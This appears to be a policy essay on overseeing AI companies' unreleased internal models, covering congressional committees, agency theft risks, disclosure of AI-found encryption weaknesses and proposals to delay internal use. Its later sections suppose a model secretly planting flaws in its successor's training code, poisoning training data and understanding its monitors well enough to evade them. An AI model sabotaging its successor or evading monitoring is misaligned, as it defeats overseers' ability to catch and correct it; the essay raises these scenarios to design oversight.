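Companies might volunteer more if they got something in return. Stix and colleagues suggest a bargain in which a company tells the government about its internal systems in exchange for power for its data centres and help with security, drawing on what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. The government would get information it can't easily obtain otherwise.

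The bargain would work better as an addition to legal duties than as a replacement for them. A company with enough electricity and confidence in its own security could decline, and executives hiding a project would have the strongest reason to decline. Officials who had promised a company electricity might also be reluctant to withdraw it over a late or evasive report, especially if they depended on the company's AI. The government could reduce this problem by setting the terms in advance and having one agency provide the support while another judges the reports. It would also have to check that the reports are accurate, or a company could get the benefits just by writing a good summary.

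Helping with security could also give the government more control over a model. If intelligence officers guard the weights, they need some access to the company's systems, and a president might try to exploit that access. The agreement should therefore cover what the officers may do with the model as well as what the company must disclose about it.

### Agencies as targets for theft

If one agency holds reports from every leading AI company, thieves could steal them all from one place. Government leaks do happen, and in 2025 a federal employee exposed access to xAI's models.

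California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports about internal use. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, companies submit these reports through a secure online portal, which the public can also use to report incidents. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to authorised staff. Neither law sets a technical standard, such as keeping the reports on computers with no internet connection, and restricting which staff may read a file does little to stop someone who breaks into the server.

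Hackers have attacked similar collections before. In 2016 they broke into EDGAR, the database where American companies file their financial reports, and read earnings results before publication. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs the database, later alleged that traders made at least $4.1 million from the stolen information. In January 2024 an intruder entered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's online system that held chemical plants' security plans. The agency found no evidence that the intruder copied anything, but warned companies that the intruder might have had access to the plans.

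These cases show that the danger is real, but its size depends on what companies submit. The earnings results were valuable because a thief could trade on them immediately. A quarterly summary in which a company reports that it considers the risk low contains no weights or training methods, and would be worth little even to a rival. It might reveal that a strong unreleased model exists, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already made that public. Incident reports need more protection if they describe a weakness the company hasn't fixed. The EU's AI Office could become the most attractive target of the three, because its powers extend to source code.

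The risk of theft is therefore a weak argument against the reports California requires now, but a stronger one against sending an agency everything an overseer might want to see. Officials could read the most sensitive material at the company instead of collecting it. The agency would keep a list of models, who can use them and how many chips they run on, while test logs and training code stayed on the company's servers. SB 53 already requires companies to keep unredacted originals of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services an explicit right to inspect them.

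Agencies can also make reports safer by sharing them less, but the reports then become less useful. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't list the summaries of risk from internal use among the reports they may pass on. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because those summaries may be the most likely source of information about national security, which a state emergency office has little power to act on. New York's office may send summaries to other government bodies, and the summaries remain exempt from public records requests. Each transfer creates another copy that could be stolen, so the office should send a summary only to people who could act on it.

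## Whether cleared officials and legislators can be an effective check

A company could avoid arguments over redactions by giving the full facts to a few people with the power to act on them. They would belong to a cleared body, meaning a government office or legislative committee whose members may lawfully receive secret information. The company would tell them which internal models it has, who uses them and for what, and would share the evidence it cuts from public reports. The members would keep the details secret and decide on the public's behalf whether anything was wrong, so voters would see only the outcome or nothing at all.

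Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the November assessment because competitors could have used it. A committee could read that evidence without helping any competitor, unless a member leaked it. But the members also need to understand what they read and have the power and the will to intervene. They are least likely to have the will when their own boss is misusing the models.

### The danger of informing only the executive

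Heads of state are among the people most likely to seize power with AI. A company's chief executive who wanted to take over a country would have to defeat the army or win it over, whereas a president already commands it. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt write in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that elected governments, rather than soldiers, have caused most democratic breakdowns since the Cold War ended. A leader who ignores a court ruling or an election result still needs officials to cooperate, and Forethought worries that AI could replace them.

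Suppose a company tells the president's staff, and nobody else, that it has a model able to do most of an intelligence agency's work. The president could ask for early access, tell the company to keep quiet for national security reasons, and decide what Congress hears. The few executives who had exclusive access to the model would then share it with the president, and both would have a reason to keep everyone else out. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to bring in the president early to protect their project.

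Keeping the executive ignorant would create other problems, because its intelligence agencies know which foreign hackers are active, its laboratories can test whether a model helps to build weapons, and its officials can order a company to stop. If the executive knows nothing, the company's leaders keep their advantage over everyone. The objection is therefore a reason to inform other people as well, especially people the president can't fire.

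### The White House and the Commerce Department's AI centre

The main American office for testing AI models has recently moved closer to the president. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

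The story relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI. But an earlier report is consistent with it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, so CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

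A testing office that nobody listens to isn't much of a check. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and money, and it needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while METR raised commitments worth seven times CAISSI's budget in six months. In April the government hired a director for CAISSI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in.

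Critics worry that officials could alter or bury CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has published evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would now struggle to notice if it did, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. In August, members of Congress started asking why it had stopped.

The new reporting line matters most if the president's own staff misuse a model. If CAISSI's testers discovered that White House staff were using an unreleased model to spy on political opponents, the testers would be expected to tell the White House. They could go to Congress instead, but might lose their jobs for it.

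The testing rules are also hard to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) had earlier found that many details of the process were confidential. Reuters says the framework covers tests "before deployment", so it is unclear whether companies should submit models they never plan to release.

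Congress could make CAISSI more independent. In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would write CAISSI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law could also specify whom the director answers to and what CAISSI must publish.

### Britain as a second overseer

An American president can't fire a foreign government's testers or edit their reports. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American companies' new models before release. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies examine new models first. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. Stan's *White House wants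 US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies".

Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites Politico's reporting that the companies didn't object. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model to the institute, so the request may not fully explain the decision.

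The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American companies could again give the institute early access.

The White House couldn't change the British testers' conclusions, but it could keep them from seeing a model. It needed no law or court order, because the British institute's access depends on the goodwill of companies that have a lot to lose by annoying their own government. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it has a legal right to demand documents. If American agencies test models first and answer to the White House, the president's staff will learn about a dangerous model before any independent government tester does.

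The American security concern has some merit, since every government with access to a model is another target for hackers and another possible source of leaks. Testers can reduce this risk by querying the model on the company's servers without holding the weights. Britain might also use what it learns to its own advantage. And because the institute is part of the British government, it would be a poor check on a British prime minister.

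A second overseer is most useful when the first has gone quiet, as CAISSI has. To fill that role, the institute would need access that the White House can't easily withdraw, and permission to warn the US Congress as well as its own ministers and the company.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a small group of legislators deep access to a secret and dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the American nuclear programme under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, people who have studied the committee consider it one of the most powerful in the history of Congress.

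The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to provide any atomic information the committee requested. The committee insisted on hearing about pending decisions so that it could influence them.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had people who could understand what it was told. It employed about 20 staff, while the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. Each house supplied nine members, no more than five of them from one party. Many members stayed for years, partly because they didn't have to give up another committee seat to join.

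Perhaps most importantly, the committee could retaliate against officials who withheld information from it. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission from 1953, withheld some information, saying his advice to President Eisenhower was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson led a bitter fight against him. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the Senate rejected him as Commerce Secretary in 1959. His successor, John McCone, won the committee's approval only after assuring its members that he shared their view of how to run the commission. From 1951 the commission also had to put some decisions, such as sharing atomic data with other countries, before the committee for 30 days.

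The committee was fairly passive in using these powers until late 1949, three years after Congress created it. An AI committee that took as long to become assertive would miss several generations of internal models.

Critics thought the committee was too close to the people it oversaw. Its members wanted nuclear power to succeed and often urged a cautious commission to expand. Senator Stuart Symington, who joined in 1971, was shocked by its relations with the commission and the Pentagon, and by the influence of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who promoted nuclear submarines. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it the next year, amid growing concern about reactor safety, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons.

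Bipartisan membership didn't prevent this, because the committee's Democrats and Republicans agreed about nuclear power. Other legislators couldn't correct them because the committee didn't share its information. Symington had spent 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. An AI committee could have the same problem if its members mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. If they learned that a company had automated most of its research, they might ask only how to help it go faster.

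The committee's small size didn't guarantee secrecy either. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member, said on television that American scientists wanted to build a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one used on Nagasaki. He revealed that work on a hydrogen bomb existed, but nothing about how to make one.

### The briefings on warrantless surveillance

Briefing legislators on another secret programme had much weaker results. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people in the United States with suspected links to al-Qaeda. CBS News reported that a small group of congressional leaders received briefings on the programme.

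One of them was Jay Rockefeller, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. After a briefing on 17 July 2003, he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter, quoted by Media Matters (2006). He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult staff or counsel, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". According to Talking Points Memo, he couldn't even discuss the programme with other senators on his committee. The blog emptywheel (2008) recounts that Jane Harman, his counterpart in the House, also had difficulty with the ban on consulting aides. The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to a timeline by EFF, a digital rights group.

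The law already required the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", the same wording that had worked so well for the atomic committee. The requirement achieved little here because the White House decided who heard about the programme and whom they could ask for advice. Rockefeller's committee had staff with security clearances, but he wasn't allowed to consult them.

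Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, rejected this account when Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005. The Washington Times (2005) reports that Roberts was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had had deep concerns. Roberts also accused him of feigning helplessness, since senators have considerable power over the executive. He had a point, because Rockefeller could have tried to block other legislation, or even revealed the programme on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say. But a responsible senator would want to be confident that a programme was illegal before acting so drastically, and Rockefeller couldn't ask a lawyer.

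The briefings also gave the administration a defence. In a statement reproduced in a court exhibit on EFF's website, Bush said leaders in Congress had been briefed more than a dozen times. Rockefeller replied that members had never had a chance to approve or disapprove the programme, according to a statement reposted by Progress Pond. A poor briefing can therefore be worse than none if it lets the executive claim that someone is checking. An AI company could make the same claim after giving a few senators a slide presentation about an internal model.

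Lawyers inside the government had more effect than the legislators. In March 2004, Justice Department officials concluded that part of the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme was unlawful and prepared to resign, and President Bush changed it. They could read and judge the legal arguments, and the president would have found their resignations hard to explain.

Most people learned of the programme only when the New York Times revealed it in December 2005. Even then, Congress struggled to get documents. In a June 2007 letter sent with a subpoena, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2007) said it had made at least nine formal requests over the previous 18 months.

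### Who checks the overseers?

Better staff and more time would have helped Rockefeller to judge the programme, but voters still couldn't have judged Rockefeller. The political theorist Rahul Sagar examines this problem in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Sagar accepts that governments need some secrets and asks how citizens can know that officials aren't using secrecy to hide wrongdoing. His argument goes roughly like this:

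1. Citizens can't judge a secret policy themselves, so someone has to examine it for them.
2. Judges rarely know enough to dispute an official's claim that releasing information would be dangerous, so they tend to defer.
3. Legislators can learn more, but they also have to work in secret. Citizens can't tell whether they are diligent, lazy or complicit.
4. Anyone appointed to check the legislators would need the same secrets, which leaves citizens with the same problem.
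5. Citizens therefore depend heavily on officials who leak and journalists who publish, although these people have interests of their own and may be hard to hold to account.

Sagar thinks a leak can be justified if the leaker has clear evidence of wrongdoing and reveals no more than necessary. Ideally, he thinks, leakers should give their names so that others can judge their motives. He doesn't regard leaks as a tidy solution. The New York Times, for example, held its story on the surveillance programme for about a year after officials argued that publication would harm security. Leaks may also become rarer at AI companies as agents replace staff.

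One reply is that citizens can judge how officials keep a secret without knowing what it is. Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy can keep secrets if the decision to keep them is open to public debate. Voters who can't assess a model's hacking ability can still see whether a committee has engineers, how often it meets and whether companies refuse its requests. If the rules for the surveillance briefings had been public, anyone could have seen that the members had no help.

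Defenders of oversight can also point to rivalry between the parties, since an opposition member gains by exposing a chair who ignores a danger. But this works only if the parties disagree, which they didn't on nuclear power. A member who wants to embarrass a rival may also exaggerate, and voters can't check the claim.

Some facts about AI go out of date faster than many state secrets. A nuclear weapon's design can stay dangerous for decades, whereas a model's test scores are of little use to rivals once stronger models are on sale. A committee could therefore publish its findings about a model's capabilities and use after a year, withholding the training methods, and voters could compare what the members had known with what they had done. Members who expected this would have a reason to take care. Delayed publication wouldn't help if someone seized power before the year was up.

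These replies don't remove the need for trust, but they make that trust better informed. A well-designed system would also make it hard for any one person to hide an abuse.

### Designing a stronger check

Some American politicians and researchers want to revive the atomic model. In December 2026 Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator, cited the nuclear precedent in calling for a bipartisan joint committee on AI with full power to pass laws and oversee the industry. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also proposes one in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, because of the danger from automated AI research. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) describes a similar committee for intelligence, which the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks recommended, but Congress didn't create it.

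Congress currently has a much weaker check. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus in November that will arrange briefings from developers, officials and independent experts. A caucus is informal and can't force anyone to testify. In August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security lapses. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) states that both companies sent some information, but less than the members had asked for.

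A stronger system could combine several features:

| Feature | What it adds | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| overseers in several branches of government | the president can't dismiss them all | they may all rely on one office for information |
| members from both parties | someone has a motive to object | the parties may want the same thing |
| technical and legal staff | members can judge what they hear | more people can leak, and some may hope for jobs at AI companies |
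| courts | judges the president can't fire can settle disputes over access | judges may defer, or hear only the government's side |
| a duty to publish that a secret exists | outsiders know to ask about it | they may be unable to act on so little |

Adding overseers helps much less if they share a source of information. Suppose each overseer who hears of an abuse has a 50% chance of objecting, and each source hides the abuse 40% of the time. If three overseers all rely on one White House office, the chance that nobody objects is 48%. If each has a separate source, it falls to 34%. With ten overseers, the figures are 40% and 3%. Real overseers and sources influence one another, so the benefit of separate sources would be smaller in practice, but the example shows why companies should report to Congress directly instead of through the White House. Congress should also hear from employees and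 outside evaluators, since companies can hide abuses too.

Secret courts have a mixed record. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve wiretaps on suspected spies, but the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme bypassed it. Until 2006, the presiding judge was the only one of the court's judges who knew about the programme. From 1979 to 2012 the court rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications, although the government changed or withdrew others after judges raised concerns. Judges seem better suited to deciding whether a company may withhold a document from a committee than to deciding whether a model is safe.

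A duty to publish that a secret exists would turn deep secrets into shallow ones with little harm to security. A committee could report how many unreleased models companies had told it about, how many of its requests they had refused, and whether any member had an unresolved objection. In 2003, the public could have learned from such a notice that a senator was worried about a secret programme, without learning whose calls the government was intercepting.

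A warning from a cleared legislator may not be enough. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, said publicly that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting a surveillance law. Congress renewed the law anyway. Most people found out that the government was collecting their phone records in bulk only after Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

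The committee would also need power over the companies. The atomic committee could threaten an agency's budget and its leaders' careers, but AI companies are private and choose their own chief executives. Congress could require them to notify the committee and wait a set number of days before using a powerful new model internally. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't veto executive decisions without passing a law, so the committee couldn't order an agency to block the model. But the committee could use the waiting period to question the company, call for an agency to act under existing law, or propose a new law.

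If all of this failed, the committee would need a lawful way to go public. Senate rules let the Intelligence Committee vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. A similar rule for AI would let legislators reveal that a company had a dangerous model and who was using it, without revealing how the company built it.

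## Telling the public, and requiring release of the models

When a legislator reveals that a company has a dangerous model, the public may also learn a few facts about it, such as how well it hacks and who works with it, but people still can't use it. Campaigners for transparency may want the public to know that a model exists, to know more about it, or to be able to use it, and each of these gives outsiders a different kind of check.

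Admitting that a model exists, as Anthropic did with its November model, does a company little harm, because rivals already assume that the leading companies have better models than the ones they sell. The admission is also a weak check on the company, since it can decline to answer questions about the model.

Publishing facts about a model's abilities, users and safeguards lets outsiders prepare for the model and debate whether the company is taking too much risk, though some of these facts also help rivals or attackers. The company does most of the measuring, so the public needs an independent evaluator or a leak to catch a false claim.

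Public use lets people test the company's claims and reduces exclusive access, which published information cannot do. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the US government's order in June led Anthropic to shut down its public model, more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking for it back, partly because they needed it to patch networks. But release gives criminals and rivals more than other forms of transparency do, because criminals can attack the filters and rivals can distil the model. The company also keeps some advantage after release, since its own staff can use a version without filters and run far more copies.

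### What the public learned about weaknesses in encryption

Publishing facts is especially hard when a model can break encryption, because nearly everyone depends on encryption and nobody can replace it quickly. In late 2026, unreleased models produced two sets of findings about encryption. Anthropic published one set in full, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept the details of the other secret.

Most encryption today relies on RSA or elliptic curves, methods that a large quantum computer could break. Governments and companies are slowly replacing them with "post-quantum" methods. Many of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

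Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models uncovered the main finding in Anthropic's published research on lattices. On 16 November, Anthropic sent the results privately to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It published them on 30 November, the same day that CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared.

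The main result is a faster attack for quantum computers. When the lattice has a fixed number of building blocks, each of size n, the attack takes n^O(log n) steps. Ignoring constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2^64 steps when n is 256 and 2^81 when n is 512. An attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512, so larger blocks add much less security against the new attack.

This doesn't break the American post-quantum standards, which keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding blocks. The constants are also enormous. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, and it advised everyone to keep switching to post-quantum encryption. Anyone with the right training can read the papers and dispute that advice.

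The secret findings concern encryption that people rely on now. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

The public first heard on 2 December, when American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) still urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch immediately. It didn't specify which methods were weak (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Some companies knew more, including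 the internet company Cloudflare, whose head, Matthew Prince, said it had received a briefing but couldn't yet share all the details (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

| When | Who learned something | What they learned | What they could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in the months before December | the US government | the weaknesses in current encryption | presumably the findings themselves |
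| 16 November | several cryptographers | Anthropic's lattice results | the mathematics |
| 30 November | everyone | the lattice papers and CIRG's assessment | the mathematics |
| by 3 December | Cloudflare | something about the weaknesses, in confidence | unknown |
| 2 December | everyone | AI companies had found weaknesses in some current encryption | almost nothing |
| 3 December | everyone | British officials confirmed that there was a secret discovery | that a second government agreed |
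| 5 December | everyone | the weaknesses are mathematical, and don't affect the post-quantum standards | almost nothing |

The warning had some effect even without the details. Eight large technology companies supported the faster switch the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were moving their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The warning also caused confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Within hours of the warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year moved their coins to more secure addresses. Someone who knows only that an unnamed method is weak can't tell how soon to act.

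Secrecy didn't stop people from guessing, either. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai also quotes, concluded from the NSA's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that the attack works on ordinary computers. If this is right, a hostile state's cryptographers could have reached the same conclusion and would now know to look for weaknesses in those curves. Officials could hardly avoid giving this hint, because people can infer what is weakest from advice on what to replace first.

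Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the joint statement as a strong sign that disaster isn't imminent. Readers have to take the companies' word for that, and for their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the companies aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Until the companies told the government, a few employees may have been the only people who knew how to attack encryption that much of the world relies on. Forethought's worry about exclusive access applies here. An overseer would want to know when staff found each weakness, when officials heard about it and who had access in between.

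Publishing the dates might help rivals estimate how strong a model they need to find the same weaknesses. That risk justifies giving the dates to a congressional committee in confidence, but not withholding them from everyone outside the executive branch. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign encryption as well as protecting American systems. Independent cryptographers could examine the secret findings, keep the details confidential and publish their own verdict on how urgent the danger is.

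### How software security handles the same problem

Computer security researchers have a routine called coordinated disclosure for publishing flaws without helping attackers too much. It usually works like this:

1. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately.
2. They settle on a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to repair one.
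3. The maker writes a repair and sends it to users.
4. The finder publishes the details, so that others can check the repair and learn from the mistake. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway.

The deadline matters because a maker could otherwise ignore the flaw indefinitely while attackers discovered it for themselves.

Secrecy may not last until the agreed date. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software makers prepared fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate publicly for a month, but the details came out after 13 days. The delay still helped, because many networks had installed the fix by then.

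Encryption takes much longer to fix, because banks, phone makers and websites have to replace any method that has a weakness in its underlying mathematics. Replacing the method also can't protect messages that spies have already recorded, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A 90-day deadline would expose too many people, but without a deadline, governments and companies could keep the details secret long after most users had switched. They could instead set a provisional date and require independent cryptographers to approve any extension.

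A company could disclose an internal model's dangerous abilities in a similar way. It would tell an agency and a legislative committee immediately, then the people who maintain vulnerable systems, and publish its findings by a set date. This works for a hacking ability, because defenders can prepare for it, but not for algorithmic insights, because rivals would benefit from the details and nobody needs them for defence.

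CIRG also urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. These results would help people choose replacements, while attackers would mainly learn where not to look for weaknesses.

### Three proposals for slowing internal use

Coordinated disclosure can warn people about a model without letting them use it. Recent proposals to require release came out of a debate about how fast AI should be allowed to build AI.

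*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, and he wants the government to be able to block internal use as well as sales.

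This waiting period would delay internal use without making the model any more visible. Two days later Patel proposed an amendment barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Brinton had suggested a simpler rule on 24 November, that companies could use only publicly released models for their own research, with no further wait after release.

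Patel's example is Mythos, with Fable as its public version. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, and the company released Fable around 9 June. If Anthropic had kept to those dates, the three rules would have allowed it to use Mythos to build a successor at very different times:

| Rule | Earliest use of Mythos to build its successor |
| --- | --- |
| no waiting period | 24 February |
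| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Brinton's rule | about 9 June |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | about 7 September |

Patel's date would have been later still if the time Fable spent offline hadn't counted. Neither Patel nor Brinton would force a company to release a dangerous model. The company could keep the model private but couldn't use it to build the next one.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated that Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, if applied from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are medians of wide ranges. Lifland also assumed that the rule covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

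Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated that if this continued as AI took over more research, it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks. The company also postponed its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Because the company's other research continues, Lifland estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought that figure was slightly too low.

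### Patel's argument for release

Patel's case for adding public use to the waiting period goes roughly like this:

1. Companies have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves, so the internal-external gap will widen.
2. A wide gap would leave the public and governments unprepared, and could give the leading company far too much power.
3. Using a model to build its successor is more dangerous than letting the public use it.
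4. The problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.
5. A model too dangerous for the public is therefore too dangerous to build its successor.
6. Companies should therefore have to release a model, and leave it in public use for 90 days, before using it to build the next.

Patel supports the forecast in the first premise by pointing out that new releases may become unpopular as AI starts to replace office workers. A company might then fear that another release would provoke the government, but that internal research would not. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces figures that Patel took from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than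 10% in the first half of 2026. This internal use, together with training and experiments, reportedly takes more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power.

These figures suggest that Anthropic's internal work is growing quickly, but not that it will stop selling its best models. Customers still account for about two-thirds of Claude's use, and their payments help buy chips. Anthropic's recent decisions are better evidence for the forecast. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. Under Brinton's rule, the pause would also have barred Anthropic from using those models for research, but under Amodei's it could start using them after the waiting period, and the gap might grow.

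### Is a model too dangerous for the public too dangerous for research?

The fourth premise is the weakest, because public misuse and loss of control inside a company are different dangers. If a filter fails once in every million attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and the public makes ten million attempts, about ten will succeed. The few thousand known employees inside the company may make no such attempts, so a filter that is inadequate for public release might make little difference to internal research.

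The opposite can happen too. Suppose a model secretly plants a flaw in one of every thousand pieces of code it writes. If it writes 100,000 pieces of a successor's training code, about a hundred will be flawed. Filters that block questions about weapons wouldn't catch any of them. The company would need to restrict the model's permissions, review its code and isolate it from important systems.

Patel replies that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch a group of rogue agents poisoning the next model's training data. He compares using such a model for research to deciding a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and then leaving it at home with a baby.

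The reply is reasonable if the company relies on the same monitors for both jobs, but the company doesn't have to. A dangerous answer to a member of the public can do harm as soon as it appears, whereas a company can hold a change to its training code for a week while people and other models examine it, then undo it if they find a problem. But a model trying to sabotage its successor might understand the monitoring better than any criminal does, and might produce more code than people can check. Either job could be harder, so success or failure at one doesn't show whether the company can do the other.

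The encryption findings illustrate how a model might be manageable inside a company before it is safe to release. Until the world replaces its weak encryption, a public model that could find the same weaknesses would be dangerous if anyone got past its safeguards. Researchers inside Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses and told the government. But the two companies are now strengthening safeguards on both their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used encryption, so they evidently don't think that restricting a model to their own staff is enough.

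Patel's argument is more convincing as a challenge to the companies than as a general rule. A company that won't release a model because it might misbehave should explain which safeguards make that risk acceptable in research. The attack on Hugging Face and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest that companies don't yet have a good answer. Amodei's proposals address the risk more directly. They would require a risk assessment each time a company starts using a new frontier model internally, and would let the government block that use. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

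AdamYedidia accepts most of Patel's argument but doubts that 90 days of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model is safe for building its successor. If a million independent uses produce no sabotage, and observers would have noticed any, the true rate for that kind of use is probably below three in a million. But customers don't let the model edit Anthropic's training code, and a model that behaves well in ordinary work might still sabotage its successor when it gets the chance.

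The rule could also tempt companies to release models too early. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Under Patel's rule, each extra month spent on safeguards would delay the company's research by a month. A company could also release a model in name only, at a price few people would pay or with a limit of a few questions a day. A law would have to specify a reasonable price and capacity, and someone would still have to check that the company wasn't secretly using unreleased models.

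### What rivals could do with a released model

During Patel's 90 days, rivals could use the new model for research while its own developer could not. To prevent this, Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research. This might stop a rival from immediately using the model to develop a successor, if nobody found a way around the refusals. It wouldn't prevent distillation, since a rival could still train its own model on the released model's answers about mathematics, programming and other subjects.

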